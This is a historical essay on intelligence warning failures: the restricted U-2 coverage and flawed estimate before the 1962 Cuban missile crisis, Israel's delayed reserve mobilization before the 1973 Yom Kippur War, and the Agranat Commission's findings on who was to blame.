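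The CIA wanted extensive coverage of the parts of Cuba it had not yet photographed. At a meeting that evening, Rusk objected, asking how he was supposed to negotiate over Berlin with all these incidents. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the President's brother, asked Rusk whether he had no guts. But Rusk largely got his way, and the group replaced the CIA's plan with four shorter flights. Two would stay over international waters, and the other two would cross small areas quickly and avoid the known SA-2 sites. General Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, agreed for the CIA, and the President approved the flights the next day.

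Splitting up the flights delayed them as well as making them less useful, because the CIA launched a U-2 only when forecasters expected less than 25 percent cloud. Lehman counted bad weather on 20 of the 26 days from 12 September to 7 October, the date of the last of the four flights. None of the flights covered the western end of the island, where Soviet trucks had probably begun to bring missile equipment to sites near the town of San Cristóbal by 17 September.

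It is hard to say who decided not to fly over the SA-2 sites. Lehman found no written record of a decision to avoid them, although planners had to give assurances that their routes did. Kennedy could truthfully say that he had approved every flight requested of him, but according to Holland, the CIA had stopped requesting flights over the SA-2s because Rusk and Bundy had let it know that they would not be approved. On 19 September, Carter warned the heads of the intelligence agencies that they could not stop collecting, or the President "would never know when the point of decision was reached."

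### The estimate of 19 September

At the same meeting, the agency heads approved the CIA's estimate of what the Soviets were doing. *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concludes that the buildup was mainly meant to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The Soviets might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. Longer-range ballistic missiles could give them a considerable military advantage, but the analysts thought that a submarine base was more likely and that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date." No agency dissented, but the next day McCone cabled his reservations. He argued that a missile base would give the Soviets something valuable to bargain with elsewhere, and that they might take unexpected risks to get it.

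Sherman Kent, whose views on intelligence and policy had annoyed Kendall in 1949, ran the board that produced the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) admits that "we came down on the wrong side" but defends the reasoning. His analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they relied on the Soviets' past caution and reasoned that Soviet leaders must have known how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent is also wary of worst-case estimates, because policymakers who hear too many of them will either stop listening or be frightened into a bad decision. He adds that the Soviets misjudged the United States, while his analysts judged the American reaction correctly.

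That last point is true, but it also shows the analysts' mistake. They worked out how dangerous the deployment would be and assumed that Khrushchev had reached the same conclusion. Lehman made the better criticism that the estimate gave too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet troops were manning the new sites. This criticism depends little on hindsight. Soviet crews had also just taken submarines on war patrols for Indonesia during its dispute with the Netherlands. This was recent evidence that Moscow would accept more risk than before, though the risk there was far smaller than in Cuba. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) observes that Kent's article describes many of the mental traps that analysts fall into, and concludes that being aware of them is not enough.

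Kent distinguished facts that somebody knows but the analyst does not, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from matters that nobody can know yet, such as what a government will decide next year. His analysts treated the missiles as a question about Soviet intentions, but by 19 September the question was what was on the ground in Cuba, which could be settled with a camera. Grabo argued similarly, in a passage that Holland quotes, that intelligence officers' opinions about the chances of a deployment should not have mattered, but that collecting the evidence to settle the question mattered a great deal.

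### Reports that did not reach the President

People in Cuba had seen the missiles, but they had been reporting missiles for years. Lehman counted 211 reports of missiles or related activity in the CIA's files from before 1962, all false or mistaken. Several hundred reports of weapons, some describing intercontinental missiles, dated from before the Soviets had sent Cuba any arms. From May 1962, photo interpreters checked such reports against U-2 pictures. Only three of the 138 reports they had checked by early October described missile activity that they could not link to the defensive weapons, and the pictures contradicted all three.

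This record made the analysts suspicious, and the SA-2s made them more so, because an untrained observer could easily mistake a large antiaircraft missile for something else. One source reported seeing Soviet personnel unload rockets more than 20 meters long at the port of Mariel on 19 September. Headquarters commented that they were more likely SA-2s. The CIA's inspector general pointed out that an SA-2 is about 10 meters long and that headquarters had no evidence for its correction, which he thought the September estimate had influenced. Lehman had found no sign that the estimate held anyone back in later decisions, but this example suggests that it affected how people read the reports.

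The information was also old when it arrived. Agents in Cuba sent reports in secret writing, and refugees could speak to American interrogators only after escaping. In the cases the inspector general could measure, an average of about 19 days passed between an observation and the report's arrival in Washington.

Even so, the analysts found the right place. A refugee had seen a convoy in Havana on 12 September and described long, canvas-covered objects that resembled Soviet medium-range missiles. A second refugee had seen a convoy heading toward San Cristóbal on 17 September. The second report reached the CIA on 27 September, and analysts there noticed how well it matched the first. By 3 October they had marked out an area around San Cristóbal and asked for photographs of it. Holland gives more credit to an agent inside Cuba, who had written on 7 September about secret work in the hills nearby.

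Most of the people who made this connection were not cleared to see the U-2 schedule, so they did not know that no flight was going to western Cuba or that the weather was delaying the others. Lehman thought they might have put off writing anything from day to day while they waited for pictures. The officers who wrote the Checklist did not know that Kennedy and McCone had seriously discussed offensive missiles in August.

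Kennedy had himself made it harder for warnings to reach him. He did not want news of Soviet weapons to leak before he had decided on a policy, and at the start of September he told Carter to keep the SA-2 discovery "nailed right back into the box." Within days the intelligence agencies had stopped printing anything about offensive weapons in Cuba without permission. The ban exempted the President's Checklist, but its writers took most of their material on Cuba from publications that the ban covered. The CIA's inspector general found eight especially significant reports of missile activity, issued between 20 September and 8 October. None appeared in the Checklist, and nobody told Kennedy about them in person. Kent thought that at most two or three of the eight should have made anyone stop and take notice. Lehman estimated that without the ban Kennedy might have heard of suspicious activity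 at San Cristóbal just over a week earlier.

### From the flight to the briefing

McCone returned to Washington in late September and found out how little the U-2s had covered. At a meeting on 4 October he used a map to show that nobody had photographed western Cuba for over a month. The officials argued somewhat heatedly about whether they had restricted the flights. They asked for another study, which took five more days.

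On 9 October the Special Group, a small committee of senior officials that oversaw covert operations, agreed to one quick flight across western Cuba, and Kennedy approved it. A CIA officer had put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. Lehman writes that the group gave first priority to the suspected missile site. McCone later denied that this suspicion had determined the flight's route, and Holland thinks McCone wanted to remove the restrictions on principle. By then some CIA officers doubted that the White House would trust a request from their agency, so they had shown their evidence to a DIA colonel and asked him to pass it up through the Pentagon.

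Bad weather delayed the mission until Sunday, 14 October. Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes. He did not follow the planned route, but his course happened to cross it over San Cristóbal.

The film reached the photo interpreters just before 10 a.m. on Monday, according to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history by the agency that later absorbed their center. Shortly before 4 p.m. they identified medium-range ballistic missiles. Their director telephoned Ray Cline, the head of CIA analysis, early that evening. Cline decided not to wait until morning, and at about 10 p.m. he told Bundy and Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, who told Rusk. Carter and Cline briefed Bundy in detail on the morning of 16 October. Carter briefed the President at 11 a.m., about 19 hours after the missiles were identified. McCone was away again, after a death in his family,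 and returned only that evening.

### Why Kennedy acted

Kennedy called together about a dozen advisers that day, later known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They met in secret for most of a week and considered diplomatic pressure, a naval blockade, air strikes on the missile sites and an invasion of Cuba. On the evening of 22 October Kennedy announced on television that the missiles were there, that the Soviets must remove them, and that the Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine, since a blockade is legally an act of war. It took effect on 24 October. Four days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

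The photographs made the largest difference. On 5 October Bundy had told McCone that he did not think the Soviets would go as far as putting offensive missiles in Cuba. Most of the government's Soviet experts agreed with Bundy, and McCone had only an argument to offer against them. Kent later doubted that McCone could have won even if he had spent September in Washington, because the whole intelligence community and Kennedy's main advisers on the Soviet Union were against him. The photographs ended that debate in an afternoon. They also showed where the missiles were and roughly how far construction had gone, so Kennedy's advisers could discuss specific targets and how much time they had.

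Kennedy's September statements then made it difficult for him to do nothing. With congressional elections about two months away, he had told the country that he would respond to offensive missiles, and he could not have claimed that the missiles in the pictures were defensive. In Korea, by contrast, the instructions to MacArthur had assumed that China would stay out, and no one had said what would happen if it came in. Kennedy had publicly committed himself to a response but had not said what it would be, so he could still choose among the options.

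Kennedy also had time to choose a response, because the controls on intelligence that had withheld the September reports from him also kept the discovery of the missiles secret from nearly everyone else. On 12 October, after a separate argument about crated Soviet bombers, the agencies had begun to restrict all information on offensive weapons in Cuba to named advisers who needed it. The system, code-named Psalm, stayed in force until 22 October, the day of his speech. Without it, he would probably have had to respond while reporters and senators demanded an immediate attack.

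Kennedy also had the means to act, because Cuba lies about 90 miles from Florida, where American forces were far stronger than anything the Soviets could send. A quarantine used that strength without killing anyone at the outset and left Khrushchev to decide whether to force his way through. Holland thinks the early discovery made this possible because it let Kennedy consider something short of an immediate military attack.

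### The alert

American forces went to DEFCON 3, above normal readiness, on 22 October as Kennedy prepared to speak. On 24 October, when the quarantine began, Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step below the maximum. The command controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles that could reach the Soviet Union.

Strategic Air Command raised its readiness according to standing plans. It first kept about one in eight of its B-52 bombers in the air at any given time, armed with nuclear weapons, so that a Soviet strike could not destroy them all on the ground. It moved shorter-range bombers to civilian and military airfields around the country for the same reason. At DEFCON 2, it made almost all its remaining bombers and missiles ready to launch.

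Kennedy had known about the missiles for six days when the alert level first changed. A general alert on 16 October would have protected the bombers sooner, but the Soviets, and soon the newspapers, would have learned that something was wrong. The alert was part of the response he had chosen, and it came when he was ready to make that response public.

### Whether it was a success

Bundy wrote in 1988 that the Americans had decided in time to look harder, but would have done so sooner if they had listened to McCone. According to Holland, every participant who wrote a memoir agreed that the system had worked, and most scholars of the crisis think so too. Holland calls it a success "by a narrow margin."

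Others have been harsher. Knorr (1964), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, treated the case as a failure. Alexander George, a political scientist, called it a near-failure of the first magnitude, and Gil Merom blamed operations as much as analysis. Even the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection in Kent's honor, describes the September estimate as one of the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence estimates.

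These judgments conflict less than they seem to. The estimate was wrong and the agencies failed to foresee the deployment, but they discovered it before the Soviets had finished, which was what Kennedy needed. The harder question is how much the gap in the photographs mattered. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, has argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would have changed nothing for the President. Holland replies that it is more useful to ask what would have happened if the Americans had found them a week or ten days later. By 20 October the CIA thought that the San Cristóbal site might be fully operational. If Kennedy had first heard of the missiles then, his advisers would have started their discussions under much more pressure, less than three weeks before the election.

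Holland is probably right about this, but policymakers' caution explains only part of the delay. A reconnaissance satellite passed over Cuba between 29 September and 2 October and photographed mostly cloud, so a U-2 sent over western Cuba at that time might also have photographed mostly cloud. The CIA's inspector general could not say whether flights before 7 October would have found anything. Rusk and Bundy arguably gave up several chances to discover the missiles earlier, though none was certain to succeed. Their fear of losing an aircraft was reasonable, given the odds the CIA had quoted. They were wrong to treat the flights as a diplomatic risk without asking what Kennedy would need to know to keep the promise he was about to make.

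The Americans also missed a good deal after 16 October. In mid-September the CIA had counted about 4,200 Soviet technicians in Cuba, and estimates rose to around 10,000 during the crisis, but there were actually about 42,000 Soviet personnel. *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reports that Kennedy asked repeatedly where the warheads for the medium-range missiles were and that the CIA never gave him a definite answer. Its interpreters eventually settled on the wrong place, a guarded site near Mariel. The Soviets also had short-range nuclear missiles that they could have used against an American landing. Kennedy was considering an invasion without knowing about these weapons or how many troops would be waiting, and he avoided the consequences by choosing the quarantine instead.

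Nobody in the administration took public responsibility for the missing photographs. Bundy, Rusk, McCone and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, agreed in February 1963 to say that the President had authorized every flight requested of him. McCone went along with this and told Congress that earlier pictures would probably not have been conclusive. This did little to improve his standing with the Kennedys, who suspected the CIA of leaking the story to make itself look better. In March, after a newspaper column about the missing photographs, the President told his brother Robert that McCone was "a real bastard," and Robert replied that McCone had been useful at one time.

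## Israel's decision to mobilize, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon of 6 October 1973, on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Golda Meir, the prime minister, had learned ten hours earlier that an attack was coming. She believed the warning and had the authority to respond, and that morning she approved a call-up of the reserves. But she had far less time than Kennedy, who had six days to choose his response to the missiles in Cuba, and most of her army was still at home or in synagogue when the attack began.

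### A plan that depended on warning

With just over three million people, Israel could not keep a large army in uniform. It planned for a small standing army and the air force to hold the borders while the reserves, who made up most of the country's military strength, reported for duty, collected their tanks and traveled to the front. The plan depended on advance warning. Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, writes that Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, confidently promised 48 hours, which was enough to mobilize and win control of the air. All Israel's war plans assumed that he would give that much warning.

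Zeira later disputed what he had promised. According to Gross, in *Declassified*, he told the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure after the war, that in April 1973 he had promised to warn Meir of preparations for war but not of intentions. He thought the prime minister and her senior ministers, not army officers, should judge the intentions of a neighboring head of state. This is a fair division of labor, and in October Military Intelligence did report many of the preparations. But it also gave its own judgment of Egypt's intentions, and the ministers relied on that judgment.

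### The conception

Zeira's judgment rested on an assumption that Israelis came to call "the conception." According to Shai in *Golda Meir the civilian who exposed Israel's lack of preparedness*, the assumption was that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range warplanes that could attack the Israeli home front, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Gawrych explains that senior Israeli officers believed Egypt was still a couple of years away from having suitable bombers or missiles. These officers had good reason to care about air power, because Israeli pilots had destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground in 1967. By 1973 Israeli pilots were flying about 200 hours a year, compared with 70 for Egyptian pilots.

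Many Egyptian generals thought the same way. In January 1972 the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, told President Anwar Sadat that Egypt could not challenge Israel in the air and should wait until it had an army that could retake Sinai, which it had lost in 1967. Sadat did not think Egypt could wait five or ten years, and he dismissed Sadiq that October. He wanted a smaller war, in which his troops would cross the Suez Canal, hold some ground on the far side and inflict enough losses to push Israel and the United States into negotiating. The conception fit the war that Sadiq wanted, but Sadat had decided to fight a different one. American analysts had made a similar mistake about China in 1950 and about Khrushchev in 1962.

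In late 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. At a consultation on 1 December, Zeira put the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero," according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted this but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do illogical and stupid things. Two days later, Meir told her cabinet that a war wasn't logical and shouldn't happen, "but it might." Israel could not keep its reserves mobilized against a possibility that vague.

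### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Israel received new reports that Egypt and Syria would attack in May. One source was Ashraf Marwan, a Mossad spy who was a confidant of Sadat and a son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor. On 24 April Zeira told Meir that war in May was unlikely because Egypt had no chance of winning, according to minutes quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. Meir was less impressed by this kind of argument, remarking that Israel's neighbors did not always act logically and that once a war had broken out, it hardly mattered whether it made sense.

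Elazar and Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, prepared for war with a redeployment called Blue-White and called up some of the reserves. The Egyptians held an exercise, and no attack came in May.

The alert had taken reservists from their jobs and cost the government money, apparently for nothing. Zeira had disagreed with his superiors and been right. According to Defense News' *40 Years Later Conflicted Accounts of Yom Kippur War*, the episode also let Marwan's detractors dismiss his more exact warning in October as disinformation. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports that Zeira told the commission the agent was known for false alarms.

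Some of those alarms may have been accurate. In the weeks after the December meeting, Israel heard that Sadat had postponed his plan to open fire. If that was true, the original report had been correct.

### Friday, 5 October

Egypt began another large exercise on 1 October, and Syria soon had more forces in the field than at any time since 1967. King Hussein of Jordan had visited Meir in secret. The Center for Israel Education (2014) lists him among the sources who warned of imminent all-out war, but Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute exactly what he told her.

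During the night of 4–5 October, worrying reports arrived that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, according to *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014). Dayan, Elazar and Zeira spent much of Friday morning in emergency meetings. According to minutes reported by Israel National News, Zeira told the General Staff that 11 Soviet transport planes had landed and that he did not know why. He still thought the chance of war was "lower than low." Elazar said he had no proof that the Arabs did not intend to attack, according to *'Wrong assessments'* in The Australian Jewish News.

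Israel's leaders put the standing army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves. The alert made the soldiers at the front more prepared but did little to increase their numbers.

Military Intelligence also issued a written review that day. It listed the signs of an attack at length and then, in paragraph 40, judged the probability that Egypt meant to resume fighting to be low. Grabo had worried that busy officials would miss an ominous phrase deep in a long report. Here, most of the report was ominous, and the officials acted on one reassuring paragraph. Zeira later said that the army and the government had received a "very serious warning" in the ten days before the war, though not a final and absolute one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. That describes the evidence reasonably well, but he had advised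 them not to draw the obvious conclusion from it.

At 16:45 Military Intelligence received a four-sentence message about the Soviet departures. Its sources said Syria was sending the Soviet experts home because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war with Israel. Gross reports that the government did not get it for more than ten hours. An officer on duty recalled his shift commander saying that the head of intelligence had ordered them to hold the message. Zeira said he did not remember the incident and suggested he might have been hoping for more significant messages.

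Meir was missing other information too. According to Israel National News, Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, testified that officials were still debating whether this was a war or an exercise and did not want to give her an incomplete report. Waiting for a complete report would have left her little time to use it.

### The listening devices

At a meeting on Friday morning, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports the exchange and includes several participants' accounts of the background to it.

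Dayan was asking about secret listening devices that Israel had planted on the Egyptian side of the canal. The journalist Howard Blum described them as battery-powered taps on buried telephone and cable lines, which could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones were. The few people who knew about them called them Israel's insurance policy. In May 1973 the devices had helped show that Egypt was only exercising, and senior officials concluded that the devices would give at least 48 hours' warning of a real war. But using them risked discovery and drained the batteries, which only commandos could replace. After the Egyptians apparently found other Israeli equipment that summer, the army switched the devices on only intermittently. Only Zeira could order their full use.

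Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department, testified that he asked Zeira two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday to turn on the special means of collection. Zeira refused. He told the commission that his criterion for using them was "a situation of uncertainty," and that for most of the week he had no doubt that he was watching an exercise. Under this rule, they would be used to check his judgment only after he had begun to doubt it.

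Dayan, Elazar and Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, all testified that they had believed the devices were on. Galili said he was shocked when the commission told him they were not. Elazar, the chief of staff, recalled that he asked Zeira twice that week whether he was using all his sources, and that Zeira said yes. Zeira replied that he had a duty to report only to the chief of staff, and that what Dayan or Meir knew was not his responsibility. He also said that he did not usually pass his own decisions up to his superiors. These statements do not explain his answer to Elazar.

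The facts are still in dispute. Forty years later Zeira said he had a document proving that the devices had run for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday, and had picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees that this was a real activation. Yossi Langotsky, whose unit operated the devices, said it was a technical check that had ended at least three hours before Dayan asked his question. Uri Bar-Joseph, a professor of international relations, thinks Zeira misled his superiors deliberately. His article *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) presents the misunderstanding as the missing part of the explanation for why Israel mobilized so late despite how much it knew.

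Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees that Zeira misled people but argues that Dayan knew the devices were off and wanted a war in which the Arabs attacked first. Dayan did insist the next day that Israel must not fire first, but a simpler explanation is that he feared losing American support.

It is also unclear whether the devices would have given a warning. Uri Naaman, a junior officer familiar with the material, recalled that when the devices finally came on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war. Zeira testified that they gave no indication of this until the war had started. Kipnis says the Egyptians used hand-delivered envelopes to send the order to switch from exercise to attack, so it would not have passed over the lines. Gilboa's *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded* includes the view that the affair holds no particular lesson for intelligence.

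Israel's leaders took the silence from their listening devices as evidence that Egypt was not about to attack, although nobody was listening for most of the week. Kipnis blames the leaders for trusting the devices too much. This seems harsh on Elazar, who had asked about the sources and, by his own account, received a false answer. He could argue with Zeira about Sadat's intentions, but he had no easy way to find out whether Zeira had switched the devices on.

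### Marwan's warning

Zamir met Marwan in London that night. At 03:50 on Saturday, Meir's military secretary woke her to say that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, she answered that she had known this would happen and asked what they should do now. Zeira heard the news at about 04:00 and called Dayan and Elazar.

The full telegram reached Meir's office a few hours later. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* gives a translation. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99 percent, allowing a one percent chance that Sadat would change his mind. He said that the Egyptians would build five or six bridges over the canal and try to take a strip about 10 kilometers deep, while the Syrians attacked the Golan Heights. He also said the Egyptians were surprised at how little Israel had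 done about their preparations. He thought Israel might still prevent the war by publicizing what it knew, so that Egyptian commanders would realize they had lost surprise.

The Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* says the telegram moved Israeli estimates of war from low probability to near certainty, but Zeira was still not convinced. Nobody in Washington had received anything as specific before the Chinese offensive of 1950.

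### The meeting at 08:05

Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira, Galili and her deputy, Yigal Allon, at 08:05. Elazar wanted to call up 200,000 reservists. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, enough for the air force and one armored division on each front, and said they could call more during the night. According to the minutes reported in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Dayan feared Israel would look like the aggressor if it mobilized everyone before a shot had been fired. Elazar thought that foreign governments would react to 70,000 men much as they would to 200,000, and that a large call-up might at least show the Arabs that Israel was expecting them.

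Zeira told the meeting that Sadat did not have to go to war, had not yet given the order, and might back down at the last minute. The day before, Sadat had in fact issued a directive to end the ceasefire on 6 October.

Some of the discussion was oddly unhurried. Dayan talked about policy toward Israel's Arab minority and what to do if Jordan switched on its radars. When Meir said that children should leave the Golan Heights now and not on the eve of the operation, Elazar replied, "This is the eve of the operation."

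The generals' disagreement left the choice to Meir, who had no military experience. She sided with Elazar on mobilization because she wanted Israel in the best possible position if war came. The number of men she authorized is less clear. In Ynet's account, she first decided on a gradual call-up and then moved toward Elazar's view, and Dayan closed the discussion by saying that Elazar should call up the entire reserve. In her speech that evening, *Broadcast to the Nation by Prime Minister Meir*, she spoke of a partial call-up. Histories of the war often put the number at 100,000 to 120,000.

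### Why Meir refused to strike first

Elazar also wanted to attack Syria from the air. He told the meeting that his pilots could destroy the Syrian air force at noon and would then need 30 hours to destroy the antiaircraft missiles. Dayan opposed striking before the Arabs did, even by five minutes. Meir admitted she was tempted but postponed the decision, which in practice meant refusing.

Meir expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had advised two Israeli ambassadors that Israel should never put itself in a position where others could accuse it of starting a war. American pressure had already forced Israel to give back what it captured when it attacked Egypt alongside Britain and France in 1956. In 1967 Israel struck first and kept its gains, but Meir did not think other countries would believe its reasons a second time.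 Tsoref writes in *Golda Meir's Leadership* that she and Dayan were also thinking of the diplomacy that would follow the war.

At 10:15 Meir promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, the former senator who had attacked Kennedy over Cuba, that Israel would not strike first. She also said Egypt and Syria should know that Israel was aware of their plans, a private version of what Marwan had suggested. Kissinger relayed her promise to the Soviets and the Egyptians and told an Israeli diplomat that it was now a commitment. Elazar had hoped to discuss a first strike again at noon, but by then Israel could not strike without breaking Meir's promise to the Americans.

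A strike would probably have achieved less than Elazar hoped. It would have started about two hours before the attack, hit only one of the two enemies, and left many of the missiles in place until the next day.

### The attack

Dayan told the cabinet at noon to expect war at 18:00, though Marwan had said only "towards evening." Meir surprised the ministers by saying that it might come at 16:00. At about 14:00, while they were still talking, a siren sounded, and her military secretary came in to report that the Syrians had opened fire. "So they did surprise us, after all," Meir said. When she and her advisers had met that morning, they thought they had almost ten hours before the attack, but they had fewer than six.

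The standing army therefore met the first attack with very little help from the reserves. The Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War* reports that Arab tanks on the front line outnumbered Israeli tanks by as much as 8 to 1. That matches the figures usually given for the Golan, about 180 Israeli tanks against some 1,400 Syrian ones. In Sinai, just under 300 Israeli tanks faced well over 1,000, and only a few hundred soldiers held the posts along the canal. According to Bar-Joseph's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (2009), by the next morning Israel had hardly any forces left to stop the Egyptians from driving deep into Sinai, and Syrian tanks were a few miles from the Jordan River. The war lasted 19 days, killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers and led to an American nuclear alert later that month.

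Israeli reconnaissance had followed the build-up, so the size of the enemy forces was not the main surprise. Dayan later told colleagues that before the war he had thought much less of the Arabs' fighting ability and much more of Israel's. Those beliefs make his proposal to call up only 50,000 or 60,000 men look more reasonable. He could not blame Military Intelligence for having misjudged his own army as well as the enemy's.

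### What an earlier order could have delivered

Dayan's remarks on Saturday morning allow a rough estimate of mobilization times. He expected to complete the smaller call-up by evening and have those forces ready by the next morning, and he thought the full call-up could be complete on Sunday. If the order went out at about 09:00, the 50,000 to 60,000 men in the smaller call-up would have assembled in around 10 hours and been ready for action 24 hours after the order. The full call-up would have taken perhaps 36 hours. The table applies these times to an earlier order. The last column is an estimate.

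| Order given | Time before the attack | Estimated state of the reserves at 14:00 on 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 on 6 October (close to what happened) | 5 hours | Men still reporting to their units, with very few at the front |
| 21:00 on 5 October (12 hours earlier) | 17 hours | 50,000 to 60,000 men assembled, with the first units reaching the Golan and few reaching the canal |
| 09:00 on 5 October (24 hours earlier) | 29 hours | An additional armored division ready on each front, with much of the remaining reserve assembling |

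Twelve hours would have helped more on the Golan, which is close to Israeli towns, than at the canal on the far side of the Sinai desert. Dayan's estimate may be optimistic, because he was arguing for a small call-up and had reason to make mobilization sound quick. It is hard to say whether Yom Kippur would have sped up or slowed mobilization, because the roads were empty and most men were easy to find, but the radio stations that broadcast the call-up codes had shut down for the holiday.

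Meir could have ordered mobilization at 21:00 on Friday if Military Intelligence had passed on the message it received at 16:45. Twelve hours earlier, she would have had much less evidence. She would have known about the build-up and the Soviet airlift, but the official estimate was that war was unlikely, and her ministers thought the listening system was working. If she had mobilized anyway, Sadat might have noticed and called off the attack. Many Israelis would then have concluded that she had called up the reserves unnecessarily for the second time in six months.

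## The Agranat Commission and the allocation of blame

When a minister asked Golda Meir on the second night of the war why the army had called up the reserves so late, she angrily asked whether he wanted the government to appoint a commission of inquiry immediately. The government appointed one six weeks later, and in April 1974 the commission recommended dismissing the chief of staff and the head of Military Intelligence. It found no personal fault in Meir or her defense minister, Moshe Dayan. Israelis still argue about whether it blamed the right people.

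### The commission and its mandate

Under Israel's Commissions of Inquiry Law of 1968, the cabinet decides whether to hold an inquiry and what it will cover. The president of the Supreme Court then chooses the members, who can summon witnesses and demand documents. Shimon Agranat, the court's president in 1973, chaired the commission himself. He appointed Supreme Court justice Moshe Landau; state comptroller Yitzhak Nebenzahl, who audited the government; and former chiefs of staff Yigael Yadin and Haim Laskov. Public confidence in the five men was high at first, according to JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment*.

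On 18 November 1973 the cabinet resolved to set up an inquiry into what information Israel had received about the enemy's moves and intentions, and what "the duly authorized military and civilian bodies" had concluded and decided. The inquiry would also cover the army's readiness and its conduct until it had contained the attack, but not the later counteroffensive.

Meir wanted a commission partly to avoid a cabinet debate. She had kept most of her ministers out of sensitive security matters for years, and they resented it. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* reports that Moshe Kol, the tourism minister, complained that she had invited only ministers who lived in Tel Aviv to an urgent meeting on 5 October, although he was an hour away. Meir replied that she could not call a meeting over every issue. She said she would accept the commission's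 conclusions, and that she would give a year's salary for it to find the prime minister at fault.

The commission held 140 sessions and heard 58 witnesses. It presented its main findings in an interim report dated 1 April 1974, explained its reasons in a second report that July, and finished its work in January 1975, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Most of this material remained secret for two decades. Israelis could read a censored version of the full report only in 1995, after a petition to the High Court, according to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*.

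### The officers it blamed

In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) placed the main responsibility on Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, and on Brigadier General Arye Shalev, who ran its research department. They had held on to "the conception" about Egyptian air power after it had become obsolete, and had explained away numerous warnings as signs of an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian defensive deployment. The commission found "no grounds" for Zeira's absolute promise of a warning in time for an orderly call-up. It also accused him of "exaggerated caution" in failing to use additional measures that might have produced important information, presumably the listening devices in Egypt, which were still secret.

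The commission praised Zeira's intellect and his frankness as a witness, and noted that he had held the post for only a year and had inherited the conception. But it thought he had been too ready to act as the final arbiter of intelligence in Israel, and it recommended removing him. Shalev testified that he had reviewed the conception from time to time. The commission answered that none of his evaluations had departed from it, and recommended removing him too.

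Lieutenant Colonels Yona Bendman, who headed the research department's Egyptian desk, and David Gedalia, the intelligence officer of Southern Command, also lost their posts. Gedalia had held back a lieutenant's reports that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report* adds that the commission wanted Shmuel Gonen, who had commanded the Egyptian front, suspended pending further investigation.

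The most senior officer the commission blamed was the chief of staff, David Elazar. It held that he should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week before the war, simply because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were on full alert and his own was not. It also held that he should have recommended an extensive call-up by the morning of Friday, 5 October, at the latest, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The commission found that the army had no detailed plan for its regular forces alone to stop an all-out attack on both fronts, because everyone had relied on Zeira's promise.

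This standard was demanding and close to Grabo's view that officials cannot wait for proof. The commission did not apply it to the ministers.

### Why it cleared the ministers

The commission said it would judge ministers only for direct responsibility, meaning what each had personally done or failed to do. It did not judge parliamentary responsibility, under which a minister answers to parliament for a ministry's failures even if he did nothing wrong himself. It cleared Dayan of direct responsibility, finding that the standard of "reasonable conduct" did not oblige him to order precautions beyond those that Elazar and Zeira had recommended.

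The commission applied the same approach to Meir and then praised her. It said that on the morning of 6 October she had "decided wisely," with common sense and speed, to mobilize the reserves in full despite weighty political considerations. It considered this a most important service to the country's defense.

Elazar resigned at the cabinet meeting of 2 April and told the ministers that the commission had not judged him and Dayan by the same criteria. He had a good case. Both men had relied on Zeira's assessment and believed that the listening devices were on. On the Saturday morning Elazar had asked for a far larger call-up than Dayan wanted. The commission faulted Elazar for not recommending a large call-up on Friday, but excused Dayan for not ordering one on the grounds that Elazar had not recommended it.

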